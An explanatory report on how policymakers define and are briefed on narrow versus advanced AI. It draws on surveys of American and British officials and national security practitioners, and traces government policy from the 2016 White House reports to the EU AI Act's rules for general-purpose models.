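# How policymakers understand and are briefed on advanced AI versus narrow AI

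## What do narrow and advanced AI mean to an official?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people ordinarily need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face or translating a letter. Most government rules on AI concern systems already in use, including facial recognition, software that sorts job applications, and chatbots. Governments give less attention to how capable AI will become, how soon, and whether people will keep control of it. The first subject is usually called narrow AI and the second advanced AI, but the labels fit imperfectly because chatbots are already in use and are not narrow.

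### The terms

Narrow AI does one task or a few closely related ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, gives chess programs and the ranking of web search results as examples. A narrow system can still be very capable at its task. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) illustrates "Virtuoso Narrow AI" with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which is superhuman at Go and useless for anything else. Narrow systems can be recognized by how poorly they adapt to change. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system when its task or setting shifts even a little.

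General-purpose AI can do many different tasks. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, handles text, images and audio, and can summarise a report or write computer code. Developers train such a model to pick up patterns from billions or trillions of examples, rather than programming each skill separately, and then refine it with further training.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but there is no agreed test for it. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult as the standard and split human thinking into ten abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, each worth 10% of a total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, ask only that a system match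 the median person on most cognitive tasks. A model that could never form a lasting memory could score at most 90% on the first test but might still pass the second. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the well-educated-adult test, arguing that human thinking is not general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says the lack of an agreed test makes it harder for policymakers to write good rules, and some critics think the term is too vague to guide policy.

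Superintelligence greatly exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, offer a demanding thought experiment as a test. Give tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts ten years and the technology of 2010 to work on a single problem. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. (The 2010 limit stops the human team from building an AI to do the job for them.)

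Advanced AI covers the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and the more capable ones that may follow, up to AGI and superintelligence. The level of capability needed to count as advanced therefore rises every year.

### Why the line moves

Until a few years ago the distinction hardly mattered, because all the AI in practical use was narrow. A ministry that wanted to translate letters, transcribe meetings and sort complaints would have needed a separate system for each task. One general-purpose model now does all three. Companies also build single-purpose products on top of general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a customer-service chatbot that runs on another firm's system. An official looking at such a product sees a narrow tool, but the underlying model can do much more, and one flaw in it may affect many products at once.

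Specialists disagree about where some systems belong, too. Genewein and colleagues treat AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman in a single domain. Bengio and colleagues count a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt it to many problems in biology. People also stop counting older successes as AI. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore".

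In late 2026 the best general-purpose models do research-level work. The examples in Genewein and colleagues include a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time. AI also rewrote a 500,000-line program in a different programming language in under two weeks, and found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Runs like these are expensive, but the price of reaching a fixed test score has been falling at least fivefold a year. Anyone briefing an official has to check the date of every such statement. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues could still describe AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, as reliable on some coding jobs of about half an hour. They also called capabilities "jagged", because leading systems solved expert-level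 science questions but made mistakes counting the objects in a picture.

### Who counts as an official, and how information arrives

The officials in question are elected politicians, ministers, civil servants, legislative aides and political advisers, which is to say anybody who makes or shapes policy. DeFranco and Biersmith (2024), in *Assessing the State of AI Policy*, hold that most policymakers lack the technical knowledge to judge whether a new AI product is safe or needs oversight, and so depend on expert opinion. They assert this without measuring it, though few people who work with legislatures would quarrel with it. The expert opinion comes by several routes:

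- A memo from staff. In the US Congress, aides can draw on the Congressional Research Service, which in 2023 produced an overview of AI and the policy questions it raised.
- A hearing, where legislators question witnesses, usually in public.
- A private meeting with a company, a campaign group or an academic.
- An advisory panel. The United States launched a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee in April 2022 to advise the president. The review by Bengio and colleagues is an international version: more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it, and its writers deliberately recommend no policies.
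- The press, which reaches officials whether or not anyone has planned a briefing.

These routes differ in their mix of fact and advocacy. They also convey different ideas of what AI is, and there is some direct evidence of this second difference.

### How researchers and policy documents define AI

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compares what AI researchers and policy documents mean by the term. It uses a typology from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which sorts definitions by whether they compare the machine with humans or with an ideal of correct performance, and by whether they concern how it thinks or how it behaves. The Alan Turing Institute's definition, about making computers do things that require intelligence when humans do them, is of the human-behaviour type. The European Commission's, about systems that analyse their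 environment and act to achieve specific goals, is of the ideal-behaviour type.

The team ran two surveys in May and July 2019, recruiting mainly through AI mailing lists. In the first, 98 researchers rated how far each of six technologies was based on AI.

| Technology | Researchers who agreed it was AI |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Automated licence-plate readers | 80% |
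| Software that matches a suspect's picture to jail booking photos | 74% |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Infrared cameras | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

Researchers mostly agreed on particular cases, even without being given a definition. Eighteen of the 98 also wrote their own definition, and about 13 of those were of the ideal type, describing what a system accomplishes without reference to people. In the second survey, 86 researchers were given four sample definitions. Of these researchers, 65% picked a definition of the ideal type, and 66% chose an ideal-type category as the most important for characterising AI. Krafft and colleagues then repeated both surveys with 108 and 44 researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts. In the larger repeat, the written definitions again leaned towards the ideal type.

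Policymakers are harder to survey, so the team studied policy documents instead. They took the 40 English-language documents with "artificial intelligence" in the title from an international inventory of 83 AI guidelines. Fifteen of these made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the rest, 57% compared machines with human thought or behaviour. A committee of the British House of Commons, for instance, described software that would "simulate elements of human behaviour". To check their own judgement, the team also searched for the word "human", and found it in 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of those in the documents.

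Krafft and colleagues warned that officials who define AI by its likeness to humans may worry about the future and neglect present harms, because such definitions suit hypothetical future machines better than the software already in use. The researchers in the first survey were more concerned with the present. Over 80% agreed that economic inequality, and oppression and discrimination, were relevant issues for AI, while 42% said the same of threats to humanity's existence.

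The evidence for the gap is weaker than the percentages suggest. Eighteen written definitions is a very small sample, although the second survey partly makes up for that. On the policy side, 57% of the definitions in about 25 documents is a majority of perhaps three. Some of those documents were written by companies and non-governmental organisations rather than officials, and of four human-likeness phrases that the paper quotes in a row, two came from Microsoft and a technology trade association. The word search could also misclassify definitions. Krafft and colleagues recommend that governments use a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which contains the phrase "human-defined objectives". Their search would have counted it under human likeness, although it doesn't describe AI as human-like. The study supports only the modest claim that in 2019,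 people writing about AI policy were more inclined than AI researchers to describe AI as an imitation of people.

### Thinking of minds, legislating for tools

Legislators in seventeen US states introduced AI bills or resolutions in 2022, in the same period as the warning. The state measures sampled in DeFranco and Biersmith deal with practical matters. Colorado set up a task force on facial recognition, and a Michigan bill called for a review of the algorithms at the state's unemployment agency. A handful of bills cannot represent all AI legislation, but these show no sign of the fixation on humanlike machines that one would expect if the warning were right.

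Both things may be true partly because an official can regulate narrow AI without thinking of it as AI. In earlier work on city technology policy, three of the same researchers found that government employees did not class licence-plate readers or booking-photo software as AI, though most AI researchers do. To a city employee, a plate reader is surveillance equipment, and a city can write rules for surveillance equipment without defining intelligence. The idea of a humanlike machine then appears in strategy papers and speeches, where it has little effect on which tools are regulated. This explanation is a guess, but it fits both sets of facts.

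### When the definition decides

When a law applies to "AI" as such, its definition of the term matters a great deal. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), authorities and courts must be able to apply a legal definition consistently without deep technical expertise, and it should cover only the systems that lawmakers mean to govern. Definitions based on function can be too wide. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) objects to the textbook idea of a machine that does the right thing, because a toaster does the right thing when it browns bread. The European Union's AI Act, which was largely planned before general-purpose models came into it, also defines AI by function, following the OECD's wording. That wording covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A licence-plate reader qualifies because it recommends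 to police which cars to stop.

A small difference in wording can change which AI systems a law bans. In September 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, under which some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most specialists call AI that matches people AGI, so on this wording the ban would begin one stage earlier than its name suggests. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported the definition as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, which would not by itself ban AGI.

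The bill's second definition goes further. It lists six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason, a libertarian magazine, dislikes the bill, but this argument relies on the sponsors' words. Outside evidence also supports it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that models from the company Anthropic were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A court would have to decide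 whether twice as fast counts as "greatly". On Reason's reading, a bill against a future technology would outlaw the leading models now on sale. The licence-plate reader, which the OECD wording covers, would fall far outside the bill's definition of superintelligence.

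## What do officials believe about advanced AI?

Researchers have rarely asked officials what they expect AI to become. When Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues wrote *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), they knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers on AI, and it covered uses such as driverless vehicles and robot surgery. The evidence has grown since then, but most of it is American and little of it concerns AGI directly.

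### Local officials in the United States, 2022 and 2023

Hatz and colleagues worked with CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls local and state officials. CivicPulse drew random samples of people elected to county, municipal and township governments with more than 1,000 residents. In spring 2022, 524 officials completed the survey, and a fresh sample of 504 did so in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022. About 57% of officials leaned Republican and 36% Democratic.

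The team asked what AI would do between 2025 and 2050, both in the official's own community and in the country. With the two waves combined, the main answers were:

| Expected effect of AI, 2025–2050 | Share expecting it |
|---|---|
| More surveillance | 83% |
| More misinformation | 69% |
| Weaker data security | 64% |
| More innovation in the US | 62% |
| More political polarisation | 59% |
| Higher chance of a war between great powers | 56% |
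| Weaker US democracy | 53% |
| Better local transport and infrastructure | 51% |
| Fewer local jobs | 48% |

Most of these harms were already familiar in 2022 from social media, cameras and data leaks. None of the questions mentioned AGI, superintelligence or people losing control of AI, so it is unclear from the answers how many officials had these in mind. The item on great-power war came closest to describing a catastrophe, and 24% of officials answered "don't know".

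One longer-term question was whether AI's overall effect on the United States up to 2100 would be positive or negative. In 2022 the officials split almost evenly, with 37% answering positive and 35% negative. A year later, 22% answered positive and 55% negative. In a small experiment, a randomly chosen group first read that some children born in their community today might still be alive in 2100. Their average answer differed from the other officials' by about 0.12 points on a five-point scale, which is small enough to be chance. However, one sentence is a very weak briefing, and a longer one might have had more effect.

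Support for government regulation of AI rose the most between the waves, from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The team found no statistically significant change on the individual harms and policies, and concluded that expectations had stayed stable.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the change in answers to the 2100 question, and it depends partly on how the team treated "don't know" answers. The main analysis counted them as neutral. When the team instead used statistical estimates of what those officials would otherwise have answered, the combined score for AI's benefits fell significantly between the waves, while the score for nationwide harms rose. Each official also saw only some of the questions, which left fewer answers to compare on any single harm. Officials' views of AI probably did become more negative after ChatGPT,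 but the answers to individual questions were too noisy to show it.

Of the officials surveyed, 80% wanted stricter data privacy rules, 76% wanted retraining for workers at risk from automation, and 72% wanted rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Smaller majorities backed stricter requirements for AI in court decisions (55%) and bias audits of hiring software (52%). More officials opposed a ban on police use of facial recognition than supported one. Nearly all the policies in the survey dealt with present-day systems or with jobs and incomes, so the answers can't show whether officials would have ranked future systems higher or lower.

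Of the officials surveyed, 54% did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. (Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The summary gives the first figure as 52%, and the share expecting AI to worsen mental health is 63% in the summary but 49% in the main text.) The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on long-term risks, funded the study, but the questionnaire hardly reflects that interest. A more serious limitation, which Hatz and colleagues warn about, is that township and city officials may think quite differently from state or federal ones. Both survey waves are also more than three years old.

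### British MPs and ministers

In the same month as the second American wave, YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs for Appraise, a network of people who work in AI policy and advocacy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) describes the sample as representative of the House of Commons. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports that only 23% of the MPs said they understood AI's implications. More MPs were optimistic about AI (44%) than pessimistic (27%), and more put safety first (60%) than innovation and growth (14%). Just 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI. With 108 respondents, each percentage could be off by about nine points either way, and 6% is six or seven people.

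Appraise's questions covered particular uses of AI, jobs, fairness and the speed of development. The question about speed came closest to addressing how AI's capabilities change over time, and 45% of MPs agreed that AI was developing too fast while 22% disagreed. But an MP could easily agree without any idea of where development was heading, and most of these MPs did not claim to understand even AI's present implications.

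In December 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked the British government for its view of the risks of superintelligence. In a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra called AGI and superintelligence uncertain but wrote that the possibility "must be taken seriously". This is the government's agreed line, so it is little evidence of what any one minister privately expects.

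In a House of Lords exchange in February 2026, a claim about advanced AI changed as it passed from one politician to another (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A government minister said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Baroness Berger then thanked the minister for "indicating that superintelligent AI is expected to emerge" over the next couple of years, which presented a possibility raised by some experts as an expectation.

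In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, roughly one in twenty members of the two Houses, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Signing suggests that a member thinks superintelligence is plausible enough to be worth banning, but many other members who find it just as plausible may not have signed because they dislike bans.

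### Members of Congress, judged by what they say in public

In January 2026, a writer on an online forum used two language models to assess what members of the US Congress had said publicly about AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, searched the web for each member's statements and collected quotations. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored every member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity's existence, and how far they saw AI as a contest with China. Running the process costs about $300.

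Claude found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. About 20 members, or 4%, took AGI seriously, split almost equally between the two parties. Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, for example, asked whether a loss of control by any country could "give rise to an independent AGI or ASI actor" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, suggested that the finish line of the AI race might be AGI. The parties differed more over the danger. Most of the members who scored highest for existential worry were Democrats, while the most conservative members were more likely to talk about AI only in terms of China.

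A scoring exercise like this covers every member, not just the few who would answer a survey, and anyone can repeat it cheaply. Because the same models apply the same instructions to everybody, it also allows rough comparisons between parties. Someone planning a briefing could use it to find out who has already spoken about AGI.

However, it measures what members say, which is a poor guide to what they believe. A member who has said nothing may never have thought about AI, or may think about it constantly but sit on committees that deal with other subjects, such as farming. Others may repeat a line supplied by a campaign group or party leader. The scorer also set a low bar for taking AGI seriously. Representative Eric Burlison's sample quotation called AI likely to be "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century", which a person could believe while expecting only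 better narrow AI. The evidence for Representative Dan Crenshaw was a 2023 podcast he recorded with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warns that AI could kill everyone. So fewer than 20 members may have had a clear public view on AGI, though well over 20 could have had a private one.

The search may also miss a speech, and the scoring model may misread one. The forum writer checked the quotations in the post, spot-checked the scores, and reported at least one minor mistake by Claude. Estimating the error rate for the rest of the results would require people to score a set of members independently.

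The writer also noticed that three of the members most concerned about safety had technical backgrounds. Bill Foster is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. The writer took this to mean that people who know the technology fear it. With only three people, the cause could as well run the other way, since Beyer was presumably already interested in machine learning when he enrolled.

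Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (short for existential risk), graded members' statements in November 2026 and found 42 senators in the next Congress, and 120 members of the House, who had taken catastrophic risk from AI seriously. That is about 30% of Congress and eight times the January count, but the two counts used different criteria. Amram graded statements about catastrophe, and a member can fear an AI-assisted biological attack without expecting AGI. The membership had also changed. Claude again did the first round of grading, and Amram then checked nearly every senator but looked at the House less thoroughly. Some of the rise is probably real, given what happened in 2026, but measuring it would require applying the same criteria to the record at both dates.

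### National security practitioners, 2026

The most direct evidence comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Its *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Nearly half of those with government experience had worked in the Defense Department, a third in the president's executive office, and 17% in or for Congress. Two of the paper's four authors came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The institute had found this group very hard to reach in its own work.

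The team defined AGI-like systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. This is a stricter standard than matching people at most intellectual work. Respondents gave their best guess for the year such systems would arrive, plus an early and a late date, and answered several questions about risk.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | Median 2032; 80% said by 2035 |
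| When will superintelligence follow? | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
| How likely is it that AI operates outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
| How likely is it that AI causes human extinction within 50 years? | Most said below 1% |

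The median respondent put the chance of loss of control at 33%, and so thought it a serious possibility but more likely not to happen. But answers varied widely. At least a quarter of the group put the chance at 75% or higher, and another quarter put it at 15% or lower. Respondents were also evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical.

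The Institute for Security and Technology misreported this result in its own publicity. Its web page *AI and the Future of National Security* presents the median probability as a share of people, stating that 33% of respondents "expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili went further and called respondents "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control (remarks published in Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). An official who saw only the web page or the launch would be misinformed about what colleagues believe.

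It is also unclear what respondents took loss of control to mean. The report describes AI operating outside human control, while the web page adds that there would be "no way to regain it". A brief escape by a single AI agent would fit the first description but not the second. The other answers suggest that many respondents had something short of disaster in mind, because most gave loss of control at least a 10% chance within ten years but gave a mass-casualty catastrophe less than a 10% chance by 2050.

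The survey team asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the benefits of AI leadership. About a third of respondents (35%) would accept less than 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too unsure to name a limit. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a concrete answer both to this question and to the one about the likelihood of catastrophe. The survey's most widely repeated figure, 61%, is the share of those 56 who put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. That is about 34 people, or less than a third of the whole sample.

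Even for those 56 people, the figure is a little too strong. They answered in ranges, and 16% chose the same range for both questions. Someone who thought the risk was 1% but would accept 4% could be in that group. Only 45% of the 56, about 25 people, clearly put the risk in a higher range than the one they would accept. The report's foreword nonetheless refers to "a majority of respondents", and a heading in its appendix states that most experts place the risk above their threshold.

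The choice of respondents affects the results more than any of this. Over 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. The institute recruited them through professional networks and then through referrals from other participants. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for a survey of 30 to 50 minutes. People who think AI is overrated seldom make it their job, and they would be less likely to take a long survey about it. The figures therefore probably overstate how convinced the wider national security workforce is that AGI is near, and how worried it is about it. The team acknowledges that the sample may over-represent people who think AI is an important issue. But these respondents were much better placed than a typical official to understand the questions, and they write the memos on AI that other officials read.

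The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that hosts a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, paid for the survey and was a partner in it. As a partner, it could have influenced which questions were asked, who was invited and which numbers went in the headline, though its funding could not change what the 111 respondents wrote. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published the full spread of answers as well as the medians, which makes the numbers in the report easier to trust than the summaries. The misstatements about loss of control and acceptable risk all lean towards alarm, which is a concern because it fits the institute's campaign, but carelessness or a wish for attention would produce the same pattern.

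Even specialists found it hard to give probabilities. Seventeen of the 111 gave their AGI dates in an impossible order, for example by naming a later year for a 10% chance than for a 50% chance. Two more had the dates exactly backwards. The team kept the seventeen's best guesses and dropped their early and late dates.

Some respondents objected to the concept of AGI itself. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy", and others suspected that companies adjust the definition of AGI to attract investment. Although these specialists expect AGI soon, they worry most about misuse of AI by other people. When the team asked for the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, 72% of respondents included deliberate misuse by adversaries, 51% included automated disinformation, and 39% included people gradually handing over decisions to AI.

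### Specialists and ordinary legislators

Awareness of advanced AI differs widely between national security practitioners and legislators. In mid-2026, most national security practitioners who worked on AI could estimate when AGI would arrive, and most of those estimates were within about six years. At the start of that year, only one in 25 members of Congress had publicly said anything that would count, even on a generous reading, as taking AGI seriously. In 2023, fewer than a quarter of British MPs said they understood AI's implications at all.

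Part of this gap comes from the methods. An anonymous respondent who is asked directly about AGI has to answer, whereas a politician may never raise the subject. The dates also differ, and much happened in 2026 before the practitioners' survey closed in July. For a proper comparison, researchers would have to ask both groups the same questions in the same month. The practitioners' survey can't provide that comparison, because only about 16 of its respondents had worked in or for Congress.

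When asked what the national security community most misunderstood about AI, the practitioners most often said that it underestimated the pace of change. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. This is weak evidence, because specialists in any subject tend to think their colleagues are slow to catch up. A few respondents instead thought their leaders overestimated AI or dwelt too much on its risks.

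Fake and misleading content worries all the groups. Misinformation was second on the local officials' list of expected harms, and disinformation was second on the practitioners' list of threats. Carter reports in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* that 67% of British MPs were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. A briefing that starts with this topic will address something its audience already cares about.

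Expecting AGI soon does not seem to make officials much more cautious. Among the practitioners, 32% leaned towards safety over speed, 29% towards speed, and 38% wanted a balance. The British MPs surveyed in 2023, most of whom did not claim to understand AI, preferred safety to innovation by more than four to one. This contrast is only suggestive because the two questions were worded differently and asked three years apart, but the evidence from Congress is similar. Ten of the members who took AGI seriously in January 2026 were Republicans, and the forum writer described five of those ten as concerned only about losing the race to China.

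## How did governments treat advanced AI from 2016 to 2025?

By late 2016 the US government had stated in writing that AGI was decades away and should hardly affect policy. Over the next nine years, official interest in advanced AI rose and fell several times, often after a new product or a change of government. Experts and companies warned officials throughout, including in the years when governments did little in response.

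### The White House, 2016

In May 2016 the White House science office announced a series of workshops on AI, including one on safety and control. In June it asked the public for written advice and received 161 responses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of AGI, reproduced some of the responses about the long term in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed four research topics, including how to ensure people can always interrupt a capable system. A Boeing employee wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". The Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical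 about superintelligence, but suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings.

The government mostly sided with the sceptics in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published that October. The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, expected no AGI "for at least decades" and concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified, namely deal with existing security, privacy and safety risks and fund research on longer-term ones.

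The council was more confident about timing than its evidence justified. The covering letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. But the council also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. The council did describe such predictions as highly uncertain, and a footnote gave expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away.

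It also asked researchers how a government could tell that AGI was approaching. Some said to watch for one system that could handle many loosely defined tasks, such as a robot able to do all the housework. Others expected a single method to replace the many specialised ones, or skills learned on one task to transfer to others. For example, the council imagined a system that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to write Russian poetry, and by 2023 chatbots could do both. Three months before the Obama administration left office, the council recommended that a federal subcommittee track milestones like these and report regularly to senior officials, and that companies tell the government when a milestone was near.

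In an interview that MIRI quotes, President Obama said that "we're still a reasonably long way away" from general AI, and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He still thought it somewhat prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing, so that "our kids, or our grandkids" could see it coming.

### Skynet in the Senate

On 30 November 2016 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the first congressional hearing on AI. His opening remarks, published in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, covered health care, self-driving cars, economic growth and competition with China. Later, according to the news site Route Fifty (2016), he asked the witnesses, "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Eric Horvitz of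 Microsoft replied that current technology was nowhere near it.

The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) reports that none of the witnesses saw an imminent threat, but all thought it was time to start thinking about the dangers. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, then a small non-profit, went furthest. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he told the senators, "We're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones", and asked the government to monitor the field and forecast its progress. He also reminded them that advanced AI had "seemed just around the corner for decades". But the advice the senators heard most often that day was to spend more on basic research, and according to the association's account, they were most interested in removing barriers to innovation.

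### The Pentagon asks about AGI

Some officials were keener on AGI than their advisers were. In 2016 the Pentagon's research office commissioned a study from JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. The office wrote that existing robots coped badly with unfamiliar surroundings, and that to build better ones "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence". It asked whether the necessary breakthroughs had happened. JASON answered "Generally speaking, no" in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

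JASON heard 17 speakers over three days, and seven of the talks, judging by their titles, were about general or human-level AI. Most speakers came from universities and government agencies. Peter Norvig of Google was the only one from a company. JASON concluded that AI would be part of most future defence systems, but that Pentagon spending on AGI "should be modest" because the field was not advancing quickly. It added that claims that AI threatened humanity's existence seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists.

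This was probably a fair account of what most computer scientists thought in 2016, but one assumption turned out badly. JASON treated AGI as a small research field separate from deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, and expected breakthroughs in deep learning to affect AGI "only modestly". Within six years deep learning had produced ChatGPT. JASON had noted some evidence against its view. Deep learning had beaten people at Go, a game "long thought to require generalized human intelligence", and successes in AI kept moving the boundary between AI and AGI. An official who read the study closely could have drawn a different conclusion, but the recommendations gave no reason to.

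In June 2018 two subcommittees of the House of Representatives held a hearing partly to understand the difference between narrow and general AI (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, 2018). Barbara Comstock, who chaired the hearing, said that AGI was "decades away". She called losing control of machines farfetched but acknowledged that serious people were discussing it. She said her constituents worried about "less existential issues" such as privacy, cybersecurity and jobs. She also mentioned two bills, one on preparing workers for AI and one directing the federal standards agency to support AI development.

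Brockman testified again and argued that AGI might arrive sooner than most people thought. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he reported that the computing power behind the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years. He didn't know whether more computing power would be enough to produce AGI, and considered it unwise to be "too confident in either direction". OpenAI existed to build AGI and had an interest in Congress taking AGI seriously. But he gave members a trend they could check, and he again recommended measuring progress, along with laying the ground for international coordination. He also conceded that the problems of narrow AI were the "easiest to understand and act on", since they arise in systems that already exist.

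### The European Union regulates uses, then models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted risk by "uses of AI", according to a summary from the European Parliament. It would ban some uses and put requirements on others it classed as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose system was hard to place in this scheme because it has no single use.

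The first solution was to leave such systems out. Slovenia then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate European laws. The Council's compromise text of 29 November 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), stated that general-purpose systems had no "intended purpose" in the law's sense, so selling or using one "should not trigger any of the requirements". A company that built one into a high-risk product would still have to follow the rules for that product, according to *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) by Open Future, a European think tank. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year, on 30 November 2022.

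Governments began bringing general-purpose AI into the Act months before ChatGPT's release, though people often credit ChatGPT with forcing the change. In May 2022 France, the next country to hold the presidency, deleted the exemption. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes the replacement text, which covered general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems". National governments agreed on a common position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. They wanted some of the high-risk requirements to apply to general-purpose systems, with the details to follow in later legislation, according to the Council of the EU's press release, *Council of EU* (2022). This version still covered general-purpose AI only as a possible part of a high-risk product.

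After ChatGPT's release, negotiators began to regulate the models themselves. The European Parliament wanted requirements to apply to a model before anyone had built a product on it. A compromise of November 2023, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), set some duties for developers of all general-purpose models, such as testing and technical documentation, and more for developers of models with "systemic risk". This meant risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could seriously harm public health, security or society as a whole. The stated reason for the extra duties was that these models' outputs "may not be known and understood" at the time of release. A model would fall into this group if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or if at least 10,000 businesses in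 the EU used it. Its developer would have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks, which the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) called a "marathon". The final Act set the computing threshold ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It came into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal articles, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks. In under four years, general-purpose AI had gone from being exempt to being covered by some of the Act's most closely watched provisions.

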